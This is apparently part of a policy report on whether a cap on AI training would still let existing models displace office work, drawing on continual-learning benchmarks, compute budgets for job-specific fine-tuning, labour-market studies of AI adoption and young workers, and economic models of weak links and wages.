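Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in the paper behind the talk, tested how much systems improve over a series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers forty questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels. It should need fewer searches as it works out what the labels mean. Halfway through, the researchers reorganise the database, which makes some of the agent's knowledge wrong. They run each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before every task, and calculate:

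gain = (score with memory − score without memory) ÷ (maximum score − score without memory)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it made up 15 of the 60 points it had missed. The best gain across six series was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. Special memory software often lowered the gain. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% for $18 with its full history, but only 8.6% for $63 with software that maintained a playbook of lessons.

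The failures were sometimes very basic. One agent forecast furniture sales too high, then too low, and then returned to its original figure instead of trying one in between. The systems learned almost nothing in a series on patient survival, where each new study defined things differently. But Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, had a gain of 65% on the sales forecasts, so results depend heavily on the task.

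These figures probably understate what is possible now. As of late November 2026, none of the twelve systems on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard used Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers also didn't test fine-tuning, which Asawa expects to matter most in the long run.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures learning within a single long task. Its 134 tasks give an agent at least twelve hours to work, submit results and respond to feedback. On 17 of them, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous twelve-hour run. When the researchers split the same time into six fresh two-hour attempts and kept the best, it scored 36.1. The agent therefore benefited from what it had learned during the run as well as from extra tries. On a different set of 42 tasks, expanding the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens raised the final score by 4.4 points.

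The learning slowed down, though. Across all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. The benchmark's researchers fitted the average score *S* after *t* hours with this curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max ÷ (1 + (*t*mid ÷ *t*)^β)

*S*max is the score the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steeply the score rises. The curve levels off, so giving an agent more time eventually adds very little. A person's progress in a job may level off too, but usually over months or years.

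Newer models learn faster. On 18 tasks where models started at similar levels, the amount that leading models improved in two hours doubled about every three months after September 2025. These gains came with new model releases, so a cap would stop most of them. A frozen model would probably keep learning at about the same speed, though post-training and better software could increase it.

Companies are starting to sell tools for the kind of feedback Patel wanted to give. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes a service that uses records of an agent's work, experts' comments and test results to propose changes to the agent's instructions, its skills or the model it uses. In November 2026 the optimiser and the training options were still in preview, so they had little track record.

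### The case for more fine-tuning

In a comment under Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt shared Patel's doubt that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress, but thought Patel had underestimated fine-tuning. People at work mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree. He expected that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's transcript problem, though nobody had yet made this into an easy-to-use feature.

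Greenblatt also thought that problems other than the inability to learn on the job, such as getting confused, limited models on most useful tasks. Some results still support this. On another test listed by Snorkel AI, which covers insurance underwriting with incomplete and scattered evidence, the best model passes only 30.5% of the time. A better memory might help, but a model that gets so many cases wrong at the start would need a lot of correction.

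Mowshowitz argued that companies would invest more in training models for specific jobs if AI progress halted. They now have little reason to spend heavily on this, because a better general model will arrive within months. If progress stalled, the investment would keep its value. Employers already make similar investments in people, some of whom are not profitable for years. A specialised model also wouldn't have to handle everything, since it could pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as a junior employee does. A training cap would create much the same incentive, so the amount of job-specific training companies do today is a poor guide to how much they would do under a cap.

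### What Patel changed his mind about

Patel has since come to expect much faster AI progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that by 2030 AI will at least match the best human experts in every field. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because of AI's success in mathematics. AI research also contains many well-defined problems with measurable results, so he expects AI to automate it soon and quickly produce much more capable systems.

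Patel does not think that existing models can replace office workers. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he called that idea totally wrong, saying that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor". His new forecast depends on future models, and an effective cap would prevent developers from building them.

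Continual learning might also arrive later under a cap. In a December 2025 essay, Patel thought it could take another five to ten years to reach human level. But if someone solved it during a halt, the cap might not contain the result. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computing in a lifetime, less than a third of what MIRI's agreement would allow for a new model. Patel also pointed out that AI copies could pool what they learned in different jobs, which people can't do.

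### Training models job by job under a cap

MIRI's agreement would allow companies to train existing models for particular jobs, but its limit of 10^23 FLOP per run would rule out Douglas's most ambitious idea. Within that limit, a model that uses as much compute per token as GPT-5 could be trained on 56 to 330 billion tokens. At 30,000 tokens per hour of work, that would cover 1,000 to 6,000 years of one person's full-time work, while American knowledge workers do about 100 million years of work every year.

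Under the agreement, training a separate copy of a model for each occupation would be much easier than training one general office worker. One pass through a million insurance claims takes at most 9 × 10^21 FLOP, so the company would not need permission. It could do the same for a thousand occupations, about as many as O\*NET lists. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, the computing for all thousand would cost less than $10 million. A company that tried to teach the jobs to a single model in one run could reach the limit after as few as 11 jobs.

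Reinforcement learning on long tasks would use up the allowance faster. Suppose a model like GPT-5 uses 2.4 million tokens to do a day's work. Generating one attempt and training on it would take about 1 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so a run at the limit could include roughly 17,000 to 100,000 attempts. That might be plenty for one occupation if scoring is reliable, but not if the model succeeds only once in several thousand tries. When Patel brought up the compute needed to learn from long tasks in the interview, Bricken replied that models could practise the hard parts separately, as people do.

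Specialised models would also need updates as rules and products changed. Weekly updates of 10^22 FLOP each would total 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, about five times the limit for one run. This would be illegal if inspectors added the updates together. Smaller updates would avoid the problem, and most jobs probably don't change enough to need a million new examples a week.

Collecting examples would cost more than computing, but Douglas is probably right that the cost wouldn't be prohibitive. If experts' time cost $10 million per occupation, covering a thousand occupations would cost $10 billion, or about 0.1% of Americans' annual wages.

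Teaching a model what is specific to one workplace would be much harder. Claims handlers at different insurers share many skills, so records from several companies could help train one model. But Patel's editors also know his taste and his audience, and a weekly podcast produces only about fifty transcripts a year. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay described a designer who had left a company after more than a thousand hours of conversations with colleagues, most of which nobody had written down. The reader expected a human replacement to need six to twelve months to become as productive. A frozen model would have to get this knowledge mainly from its context and notes, and current systems learn unevenly from both.

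Job-by-job training is therefore most likely to work where many people do similar work, employers keep good records, and results appear quickly. Insurance claims, bookkeeping and customer support meet these conditions much better than managing a small team does. Five years looks too short for Douglas and Bricken's forecast to come true across white-collar work as a whole, but a halt could last much longer. Over that time employers could also redesign jobs to suit the models, as Mowshowitz expects. An insurer could standardise its files and record the reason for every unusual decision, so that a model that remembers nothing from earlier claims could still handle new ones.

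## How far firms have adopted AI and what has happened to jobs

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of American workplaces use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months, according to Census Bureau data that Goldman Sachs cited in early December. Very few firms say AI has led them to cut jobs. Employment has lagged in some of the work most exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer young people, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

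### How firms use AI

The Census Bureau surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, asking each about AI once every 12 weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26, a response rate of around 10%. It found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

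Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census data with one survey of workers and another of executives. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs, and the executives' answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is what each survey counts. Firms with 250 or more employees adopt AI most, and they make up only 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs.

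But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only to 32%, so firm size can't explain most of the gap between 18% and 78%. Question wording and the choice of respondents probably matter more. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and firms may still leave out casual use. Executives may feel pressure to say their companies use AI.

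| Who was counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function (Bonney and colleagues) | Winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI at work (Allen) | November 2025 | 41% |
| US workers using it every day (Allen) | November 2025 | 12% |
| US workers at firms that have adopted AI (Allen) | November 2025 | 78% |
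| US workplaces using AI (Lichtenberg) | Late 2026 | 25% |

Most of this use is limited. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Workers' most common tasks with generative AI are writing and editing, searching for information and analysing documents. About two-thirds of AI-using firms use it only to help people with their tasks. Among firms that have replaced workers' tasks with AI, 71% have replaced only a small number.

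*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. These reductions were more common at firms that used AI in many functions and had invested in changing their operations. After controlling for both factors, the paper found no significant link between workers' own use of AI for their tasks and job cuts. An insurer that had rebuilt its claims process around a model would therefore be more likely to report losing staff than one whose claims handlers only used a chatbot to draft letters.

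Firms have expected larger effects on staffing than they later reported. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues) found in an earlier Census survey that about 5% of AI-using firms had seen their employment change because of AI, and that this share was expected to rise to 12%. The newer 2% figure counts only decreases, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable, but the expected rise doesn't seem to have happened. Firms have underestimated adoption, however, with use now 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months ago.

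In Europe, AI is also widely used but has had little effect on jobs. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) reports that almost 90% of large firms and 60% of firms with fewer than ten workers used AI in a European Central Bank survey. Many firms use AI without investing in it, since anyone can open a chatbot in a browser.

### Employment at firms that adopted AI

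Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is misleading, because firms that use it tend to be larger and employ more graduates. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) partly addressed this problem in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank. They used an official technology survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, and a register of every wage payment in Denmark to track those firms' monthly employment. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far its employment departed from that trend, compared with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

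The two groups stayed close to their paths until 2023. After that the adopters fell behind, by 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. A firm with 50 employees that grew by 4% a year would have 56 after three years, and 11% fewer is 50, so a firm could fall this far behind without dismissing anyone. The Danish firms adjusted in much the same way, by hiring less. Their number of employees with less than two years at the firm dropped about 24% below its expected level. Wages didn't respond.

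The whole shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, where employment ended up about 15% below trend. Large adopters kept their total employment on trend but moved some of it out of occupations exposed to AI. Across all adopters, employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below trend in others.

Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. A firm that plans to expand less might buy AI as part of the same plan. The gap is much larger in the occupations AI can affect, which is stronger evidence that AI played a part, although a company could also decide to run a smaller office for other reasons. The shortfall is too small to show up in Danish employment as a whole. Exposed industries are losing jobs, but the researchers attribute only about a quarter of the difference between them and other industries to AI adopters shrinking more than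 their peers.

Other studies of adopters have found no job losses. Rockwool Foundation Berlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records up to December 2024. It found no effect on earnings or hours for workers who used chatbots or at firms that adopted them, although work was being reorganised. The two Danish results conflict less than they seem to, because a survey of people with jobs can't show what happened to those whom firms didn't hire, and the shortfall at adopting firms nearly doubled after the Rockwool data ended.

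Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States for the Bank for International Settlements. They predicted each European firm's AI adoption from the adoption rates of similar American firms, to separate the effect of AI from the firm's own plans. AI raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment. These results describe the short run, and the Danish gap took years to appear.

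### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an effect on employment comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that ADP had served continuously since January 2021. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew 10% in the other three. Relative to the less exposed jobs, employment in the exposed ones is therefore short by:

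1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19, or 19%

Older workers had no comparable gap. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% relative decline, which journalists and researchers still often cite. That estimate used data to September 2025 and adjusted for shocks that affected whole firms, so the rise from 16% to 19% reflects a change in method as well as a change in employment. On the new measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

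As in Denmark, employers mostly hired fewer people instead of dismissing more. The losses were largest in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to augment their own work. Base pay barely changed. Total employment at these firms grew about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth it grew 4%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of job losses across the economy.

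They also report several results that weaken the case that AI caused the decline. The exposed occupations employ more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the decline in the most exposed fifth from 18 points to 9. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

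The timing also makes the fall harder to attribute to AI. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed jobs during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain, which leaves about 17 to explain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers grew by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the government's national American Community Survey, a change too small to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration.

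The comparison may also exaggerate the effect. If a young woman who would have become a claims handler becomes a nursing aide instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group, and both changes widen the gap.

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) make the most direct argument against AI as the cause. They used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. The risk in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its release. This risk tracked interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising that March. When they allowed exposed occupations to react more strongly to interest rates, the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more about unemployment risk.

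People who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so these records miss many people employers have stopped hiring. Frank and colleagues therefore also analysed more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT was released.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained the gap and found that accounting for them made almost no difference to their estimate. But their measure of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Their stronger argument is that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, when the effect of a temporary shock should have faded.

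Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first with enough AI use to affect new graduates. In the government's monthly household survey, recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Adding people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed didn't change the result. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites another null result that Chandar, one of the researchers behind the payroll study, found in the same survey. The survey has few young people in any one occupation, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

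AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some exposed jobs. The evidence is that the gap is still growing and is largest where people use AI to replace work. The 19% is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. Even a smaller effect could later reduce human influence. For example, an insurer that stops training junior claims handlers will eventually have no senior ones who could take the work back.

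### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

Estimates for the whole economy depend even more on what researchers assume would have happened without AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019 (31.9 million instead of about 33.4 million). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

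The shortfall is 4.5% of the projected total. The same gap would have appeared without any AI if white-collar employment had grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than projected since 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring as possible causes. The actual fall in employment since 2023 is stronger evidence of an effect from AI than the shortfall is, but those two causes could explain some of it as well.

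Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. It also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres had risen 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022. The difference between these figures is not AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count excludes positions that companies left unfilled, and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished. Goldman's own model put the net loss in AI-affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. The construction jobs also do not give people back a role in the decisions that workers such as claims handlers used to make.

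Counts of AI layoffs also depend on the reasons companies choose to give. Lichtenberg cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. A decline in models' ability to replace people doesn't explain that 97% drop. Frank and colleagues mention "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for layoffs they made because of poor results or earlier over-hiring.

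### Freelance work

Freelance sites should show the effects of AI early, because a client can replace a freelancer with a model on the next project without dismissing anyone or reorganising a department. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes a 2024 study that found small early effects, with contracts falling by 2% and earnings by 5% for freelancers in occupations exposed to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

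A newer study by Siddiq and Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, covers 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that the study found demand down about 7% in the most exposed categories. It also reports that after ChatGPT's release, a freelancer's education, job history and ratings lost about 7.8% of their power to predict who would be hired, while the freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor. Clients seem to be treating freelancers as more interchangeable, which would weaken the bargaining position even of those who still find work.

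The 7% fall came before AI could finish many such projects alone, since Claude Opus 4.6 passed only about 4% of the Remote Labor Index shortly before the study ended. Some clients were presumably using AI to do simpler jobs themselves or accepting work below a professional's standard. The study ended too early to show how clients have responded to the much better models released since.

Spending data from customers of Ramp, which handles companies' payments, show a much steeper fall. In a Ramp study cited by Mediabistro, freelance platforms' share of company spending dropped from 0.66% to 0.14%, and more than half of the businesses that had paid for these platforms in 2022 had stopped by 2025. Over the same period, AI models' share rose from zero to 2.85%. Ramp's customers may be unusually keen on new technology, and some may have started hiring the same freelancers directly.

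OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, highlights larger budgets for projects that involve AI, though both companies have an interest in good news about AI and freelancing. These projects were mostly bigger rather than better paid. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the underlying figures. Fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for comparable work, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, and the hourly contracts involved 41% more hours.

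### How long adoption takes

Employers can take decades to adopt a machine that already works. In 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, the economist Michael Webb gives the example of telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging in cables. An inventor automated this work in 1892, but the number of operators kept rising until 1920, when the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. The last of these operators stopped work around 1980.

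AT&T had a monopoly and could have automated its telephone exchanges whenever it liked. It waited because each exchange needed expensive new equipment, however few operators worked there. Suppose converting any exchange cost as much as five operators earned in a year. A city exchange with 50 operators would recover the money in about five weeks, but a village exchange with one operator would take five years. AT&T therefore automated the cities first and the smallest places last.

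AI models need no new equipment in each office, so the fixed cost is lower. But a company still has to connect a model to its records, test it, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Those costs are also roughly the same for a large department and a small one, so big claims departments would probably change before small specialist teams. The Danish results show the opposite pattern, with small firms falling below trend and large ones staying on it, perhaps because a small firm can decide not to hire its next assistant.

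Electricity and information technology each took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption, according to Webb, who dates their arrival to 1894 and 1971. AI is spreading faster by the simplest measure. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, in which the odds that a firm uses a technology (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor each year. A rise from 18% to 25% of American firms in about a year raises the odds from 0.22 to 0.33, a factor of about 1.5. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by mid-2029 and 90% by late 2034.

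We can infer little from these dates about how much work the firms would hand over. The Census data count a company that uses AI to draft one advertisement the same as one that uses it to settle every claim. Webb's own figures show how long deeper adoption can take. Computers and software made up almost none of America's business equipment in 1970, about 2% in 1990 and only 8% in 2000.

A training cap would affect the pace of adoption in two opposite ways. Computers spread partly because they kept getting cheaper and easier to use, and Webb thinks this mattered as much as firms' slowness to reorganise. A frozen model would improve much less, so some firms waiting for a more reliable one might never adopt it. But firms would also no longer have a reason to wait for a better model, as Mowshowitz argued about training models for specific jobs. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million adapting its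 claims system to a model and saves $400,000 a year. If a better model makes the system obsolete after one year, the insurer loses $600,000. If the system stays useful, the insurer recovers its money in two and a half years and profits after that.

Once firms have reorganised, they can reduce their staff without layoffs. Webb gives the example of McDonald's, where people typically leave after about six months, so the company could automate its restaurants and stop hiring. Office workers stay longer. If 15% of an insurer's claims staff left each year and nobody replaced them, 44% would remain after five years and 20% after ten. A halt lasting decades would leave ample time for this, and the reductions would not appear in layoff counts.

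Laws and professional bodies could slow AI adoption and its effects on jobs. Webb points out that some of the workers most exposed to AI, such as doctors and lawyers, belong to groups with the power to keep it out of their work, and that legislators can ban a use of AI however fast the technology advances. Claims handlers and freelance translators have much less protection.

### What low adoption means under a cap

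People who think disempowerment needs much stronger AI can point to how little work firms have handed over to it. ChatGPT has been available for four years, and companies can try the best models cheaply. Yet most firms that use AI do so only to help their staff, and about half of the Danish adopters said it had not yet been profitable. They can argue that if models could replace employees, some firm would have done so by now and forced its competitors to follow. On this view, limited model capabilities are holding back displacement, so a cap that froze those capabilities would also stop most of it.

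On the opposite view, firms have barely begun to use existing AI models. The payroll data end in June 2026 and the Danish data in late 2025, but Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November. The data therefore mostly show how firms responded to models that failed at nearly all whole projects. The Danish adopters fell further behind their path every year, and firms keep adopting AI faster than they expected to. On this view, models can already do a large backlog of work, and institutions would keep handing it over to them for years after a cap took effect.

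Low adoption fits both views equally well, because a firm that can't use a model and a firm that hasn't started using one yet both tell the Census Bureau that they don't use AI. More of the same surveys won't show which view is right, but other data could.

The Danish firms that started using AI in 2023 were 6% below their path after two years. Models improved throughout that time, so the delay could reflect either the wait for better models or slow reorganisation. Comparing these firms with later adopters could help show which. If firms that started in 2025 fell 6% behind within six months, better models would be the likely reason, and the gap should mostly stop growing under a freeze. If they also took two years, the time probably went into reorganisation, which a freeze wouldn't stop. The comparison would be imperfect, because early adopters may be more enthusiastic, and Bonin and colleagues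 warn that by 2025 the remaining non-users were too unusual to serve as a comparison group.

Researchers could approximate a cap by following companies that keep using the same model. Many businesses run downloadable models on their own computers and don't always replace them when new ones come out. If the amount of work such a company gives its model levels off after a few months and jumps only after an upgrade, the model's abilities are limiting its use. If the amount keeps rising for years without an upgrade, the company had a backlog of work the model could already do. Researchers would need records of how many hours of work the model completes and how often staff have to correct it.

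New companies offer another comparison, because they have no old procedures to rebuild. If start-ups do the same work as established firms with the same models and far fewer people, the older firms' organisation is holding them back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI are leaner and employ more senior staff, which supports the backlog view. But founders can choose businesses that suit AI, whereas an established insurer also has to handle work that suits it less well, such as claims for flooded kitchens.

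## Why the remaining human tasks may keep people necessary

Even if companies gave permitted models every task the models can do, some tasks would still need people, and many economists expect those tasks to keep human labor valuable. A process with one human step can't run faster than the person doing that step, so that person's time becomes worth more as machines do everything else more cheaply.

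### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. AI can be both in the same job. A model that drafts letters substitutes for the claims handler who used to draft them. But letters and home inspections are complements, because a claim needs both and extra letters can't replace a missing inspection.

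The simplest model assumes that output needs every task in a fixed proportion. Suppose a claim takes five hours, so a handler settles eight in a 40-hour week. AI then takes over a share *s* of those hours at no cost, and she spends the time she saves on the tasks AI can't do. Each claim now takes her 5 × (1 − *s*) hours, so her output is multiplied by:

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

If machines do 44% of the work, McKinsey's figure for software agents, a claim takes her 2.8 hours and she settles about 14 a week, or 1.8 times as many. At 57%, which includes robots, she settles 2.3 times as many, and at 90% ten times as many. Even at 90%, each claim needs half an hour of her time, so human work still limits how many claims the insurer can settle, however many copies of the AI it runs. This calculation assumes the machines are free, so nobody can charge for them, and in a competitive economy real pay would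 rise by the same factor as output.

These factors are upper limits. Real models cost money, and handlers would spend some of the time they saved on checking the AI's work.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the American economy. They call tasks weak links when a shortage of any one of them holds back total output. How much depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, while at σ = 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because they regard estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines as upper limits for σ, and most of those estimates fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

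If AI could do some tasks in unlimited quantity, and those tasks now account for a share *s* of the country's income, output would be multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti put pay for cognitive work at about a third of income. With σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. The gain is small partly because Jones and Tonetti hold everything else constant, so displaced office workers don't move to the remaining tasks as the claims handler does. The gain also depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.5, output would rise by 50%, and with σ = 0.75, it would more than triple.

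The history of computers supports a low value. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. People use far more computing power, but it has become so cheap that they spend a smaller share of their income on it. If the same happened to AI, more income would go to whatever remained scarce, including human work.

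Jones and Tonetti also consider a case that resembles a cap, in which American firms automated no new tasks after 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. At least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. Capital's share of income, now 42%, would have fallen almost to zero, and nearly all income would have gone to workers. Something similar could happen under a training cap once firms had run out of new tasks to give the permitted models. AI would get cheaper at the tasks it already did, growth would slow, and people would receive a larger share of income.

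The historical estimate is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If firms automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The 87% figure is therefore less certain than the general idea of weak links.

Some critics think weak links will matter less than this. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considered. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. But much of the faster automation that optimists expect would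 presumably come from stronger models, which a cap would prevent. Weak links should therefore last longer under a cap than in the future these critics expect.

### More care for fewer tasks

In the O-ring model, a product's quality equals the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some of her tasks, she can do the others more carefully.

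Suppose a claim involves four tasks, and a handler who spends an hour on each does them all at 80% of perfect quality. If the claim's value is the product of these qualities, it is worth 0.8⁴, or 41% of a perfect one. AI then takes over two of the tasks and does them at 90%. If the handler spent no more time on the other two, the claim would be worth 0.9² × 0.8², or 52%. But she now has two hours for each, and if this raises their quality to 95%, the claim is worth 73%. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra time she spends on her two tasks. Even if the AI managed only 70% on its tasks, worse than she did, the claim would be worth 44%, slightly more than when she did all four.

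Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, and that exposure scores overstate displacement because they add up tasks as if each were independent. Their argument is theoretical, and it applies better to work where extra care is valuable, such as handling a disputed flood claim, than to work like sorting the post. It also depends on the employer letting a claims handler spend the time she saves on her existing claims, instead of giving her twice as many.

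In the model, however, automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others. A firm may therefore gain more by waiting and then automating several at once, even if AI improves gradually. Low adoption today doesn't guarantee that adoption will stay gradual.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that people can lose their bargaining power while they are still needed for some tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. In the paper's model, automation raises wages at first because machines produce plenty of what human work is combined with. But it also crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. Investment in more machines pushes wages up again by making people relatively scarce. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative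 to investment.

People lose the race if machines can do more than a certain share of tasks. Korinek and Suh measure the stock of machines, *K*, by how many workers it could replace. With *L* workers, the threshold is:

*K* ÷ (*K* + *L*)

Above that threshold, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can use, so some have to compete with machines at tasks both can do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. In one example, there are enough machines to do the work of ten times the workforce, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. Wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before automation reaches 91%.

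Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In the first, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and wages keep growing. In the second, machines can do every task after 20 years, and wages rise slightly, then collapse before that date. In the third, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, but many harder ones remain. Wages collapse early, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has made labor scarce again.

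A cap would probably lead to something like the fourth future if permitted models can do a lot of the work people do now, or the first if they can do only a little. Firms would work through the backlog, automation would slow, and investment would continue. As long as the models couldn't do some necessary tasks, the economy would stop short of the permanent collapse in the second and third futures.

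Automation could still stop close to the threshold. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines doing 61% of all tasks, and with the starting stock of machines, the threshold is 82%. If permitted models took over 44% of the work people still do, machines would do 78% of all tasks, and if they took over 57%, machines would do 83%. The table uses Korinek and Suh's equations and starting values for these cases, with the starting wage set at 1.

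| Share of today's human work automated | Wage if the stock of machines has not grown | Wage once investment has caught up | Growth in the stock of machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.4 times |
| 44% | 0.53 | 2.5 | 3.9 times |
| 57% | 0.36 | 3.9 | 6.7 times |
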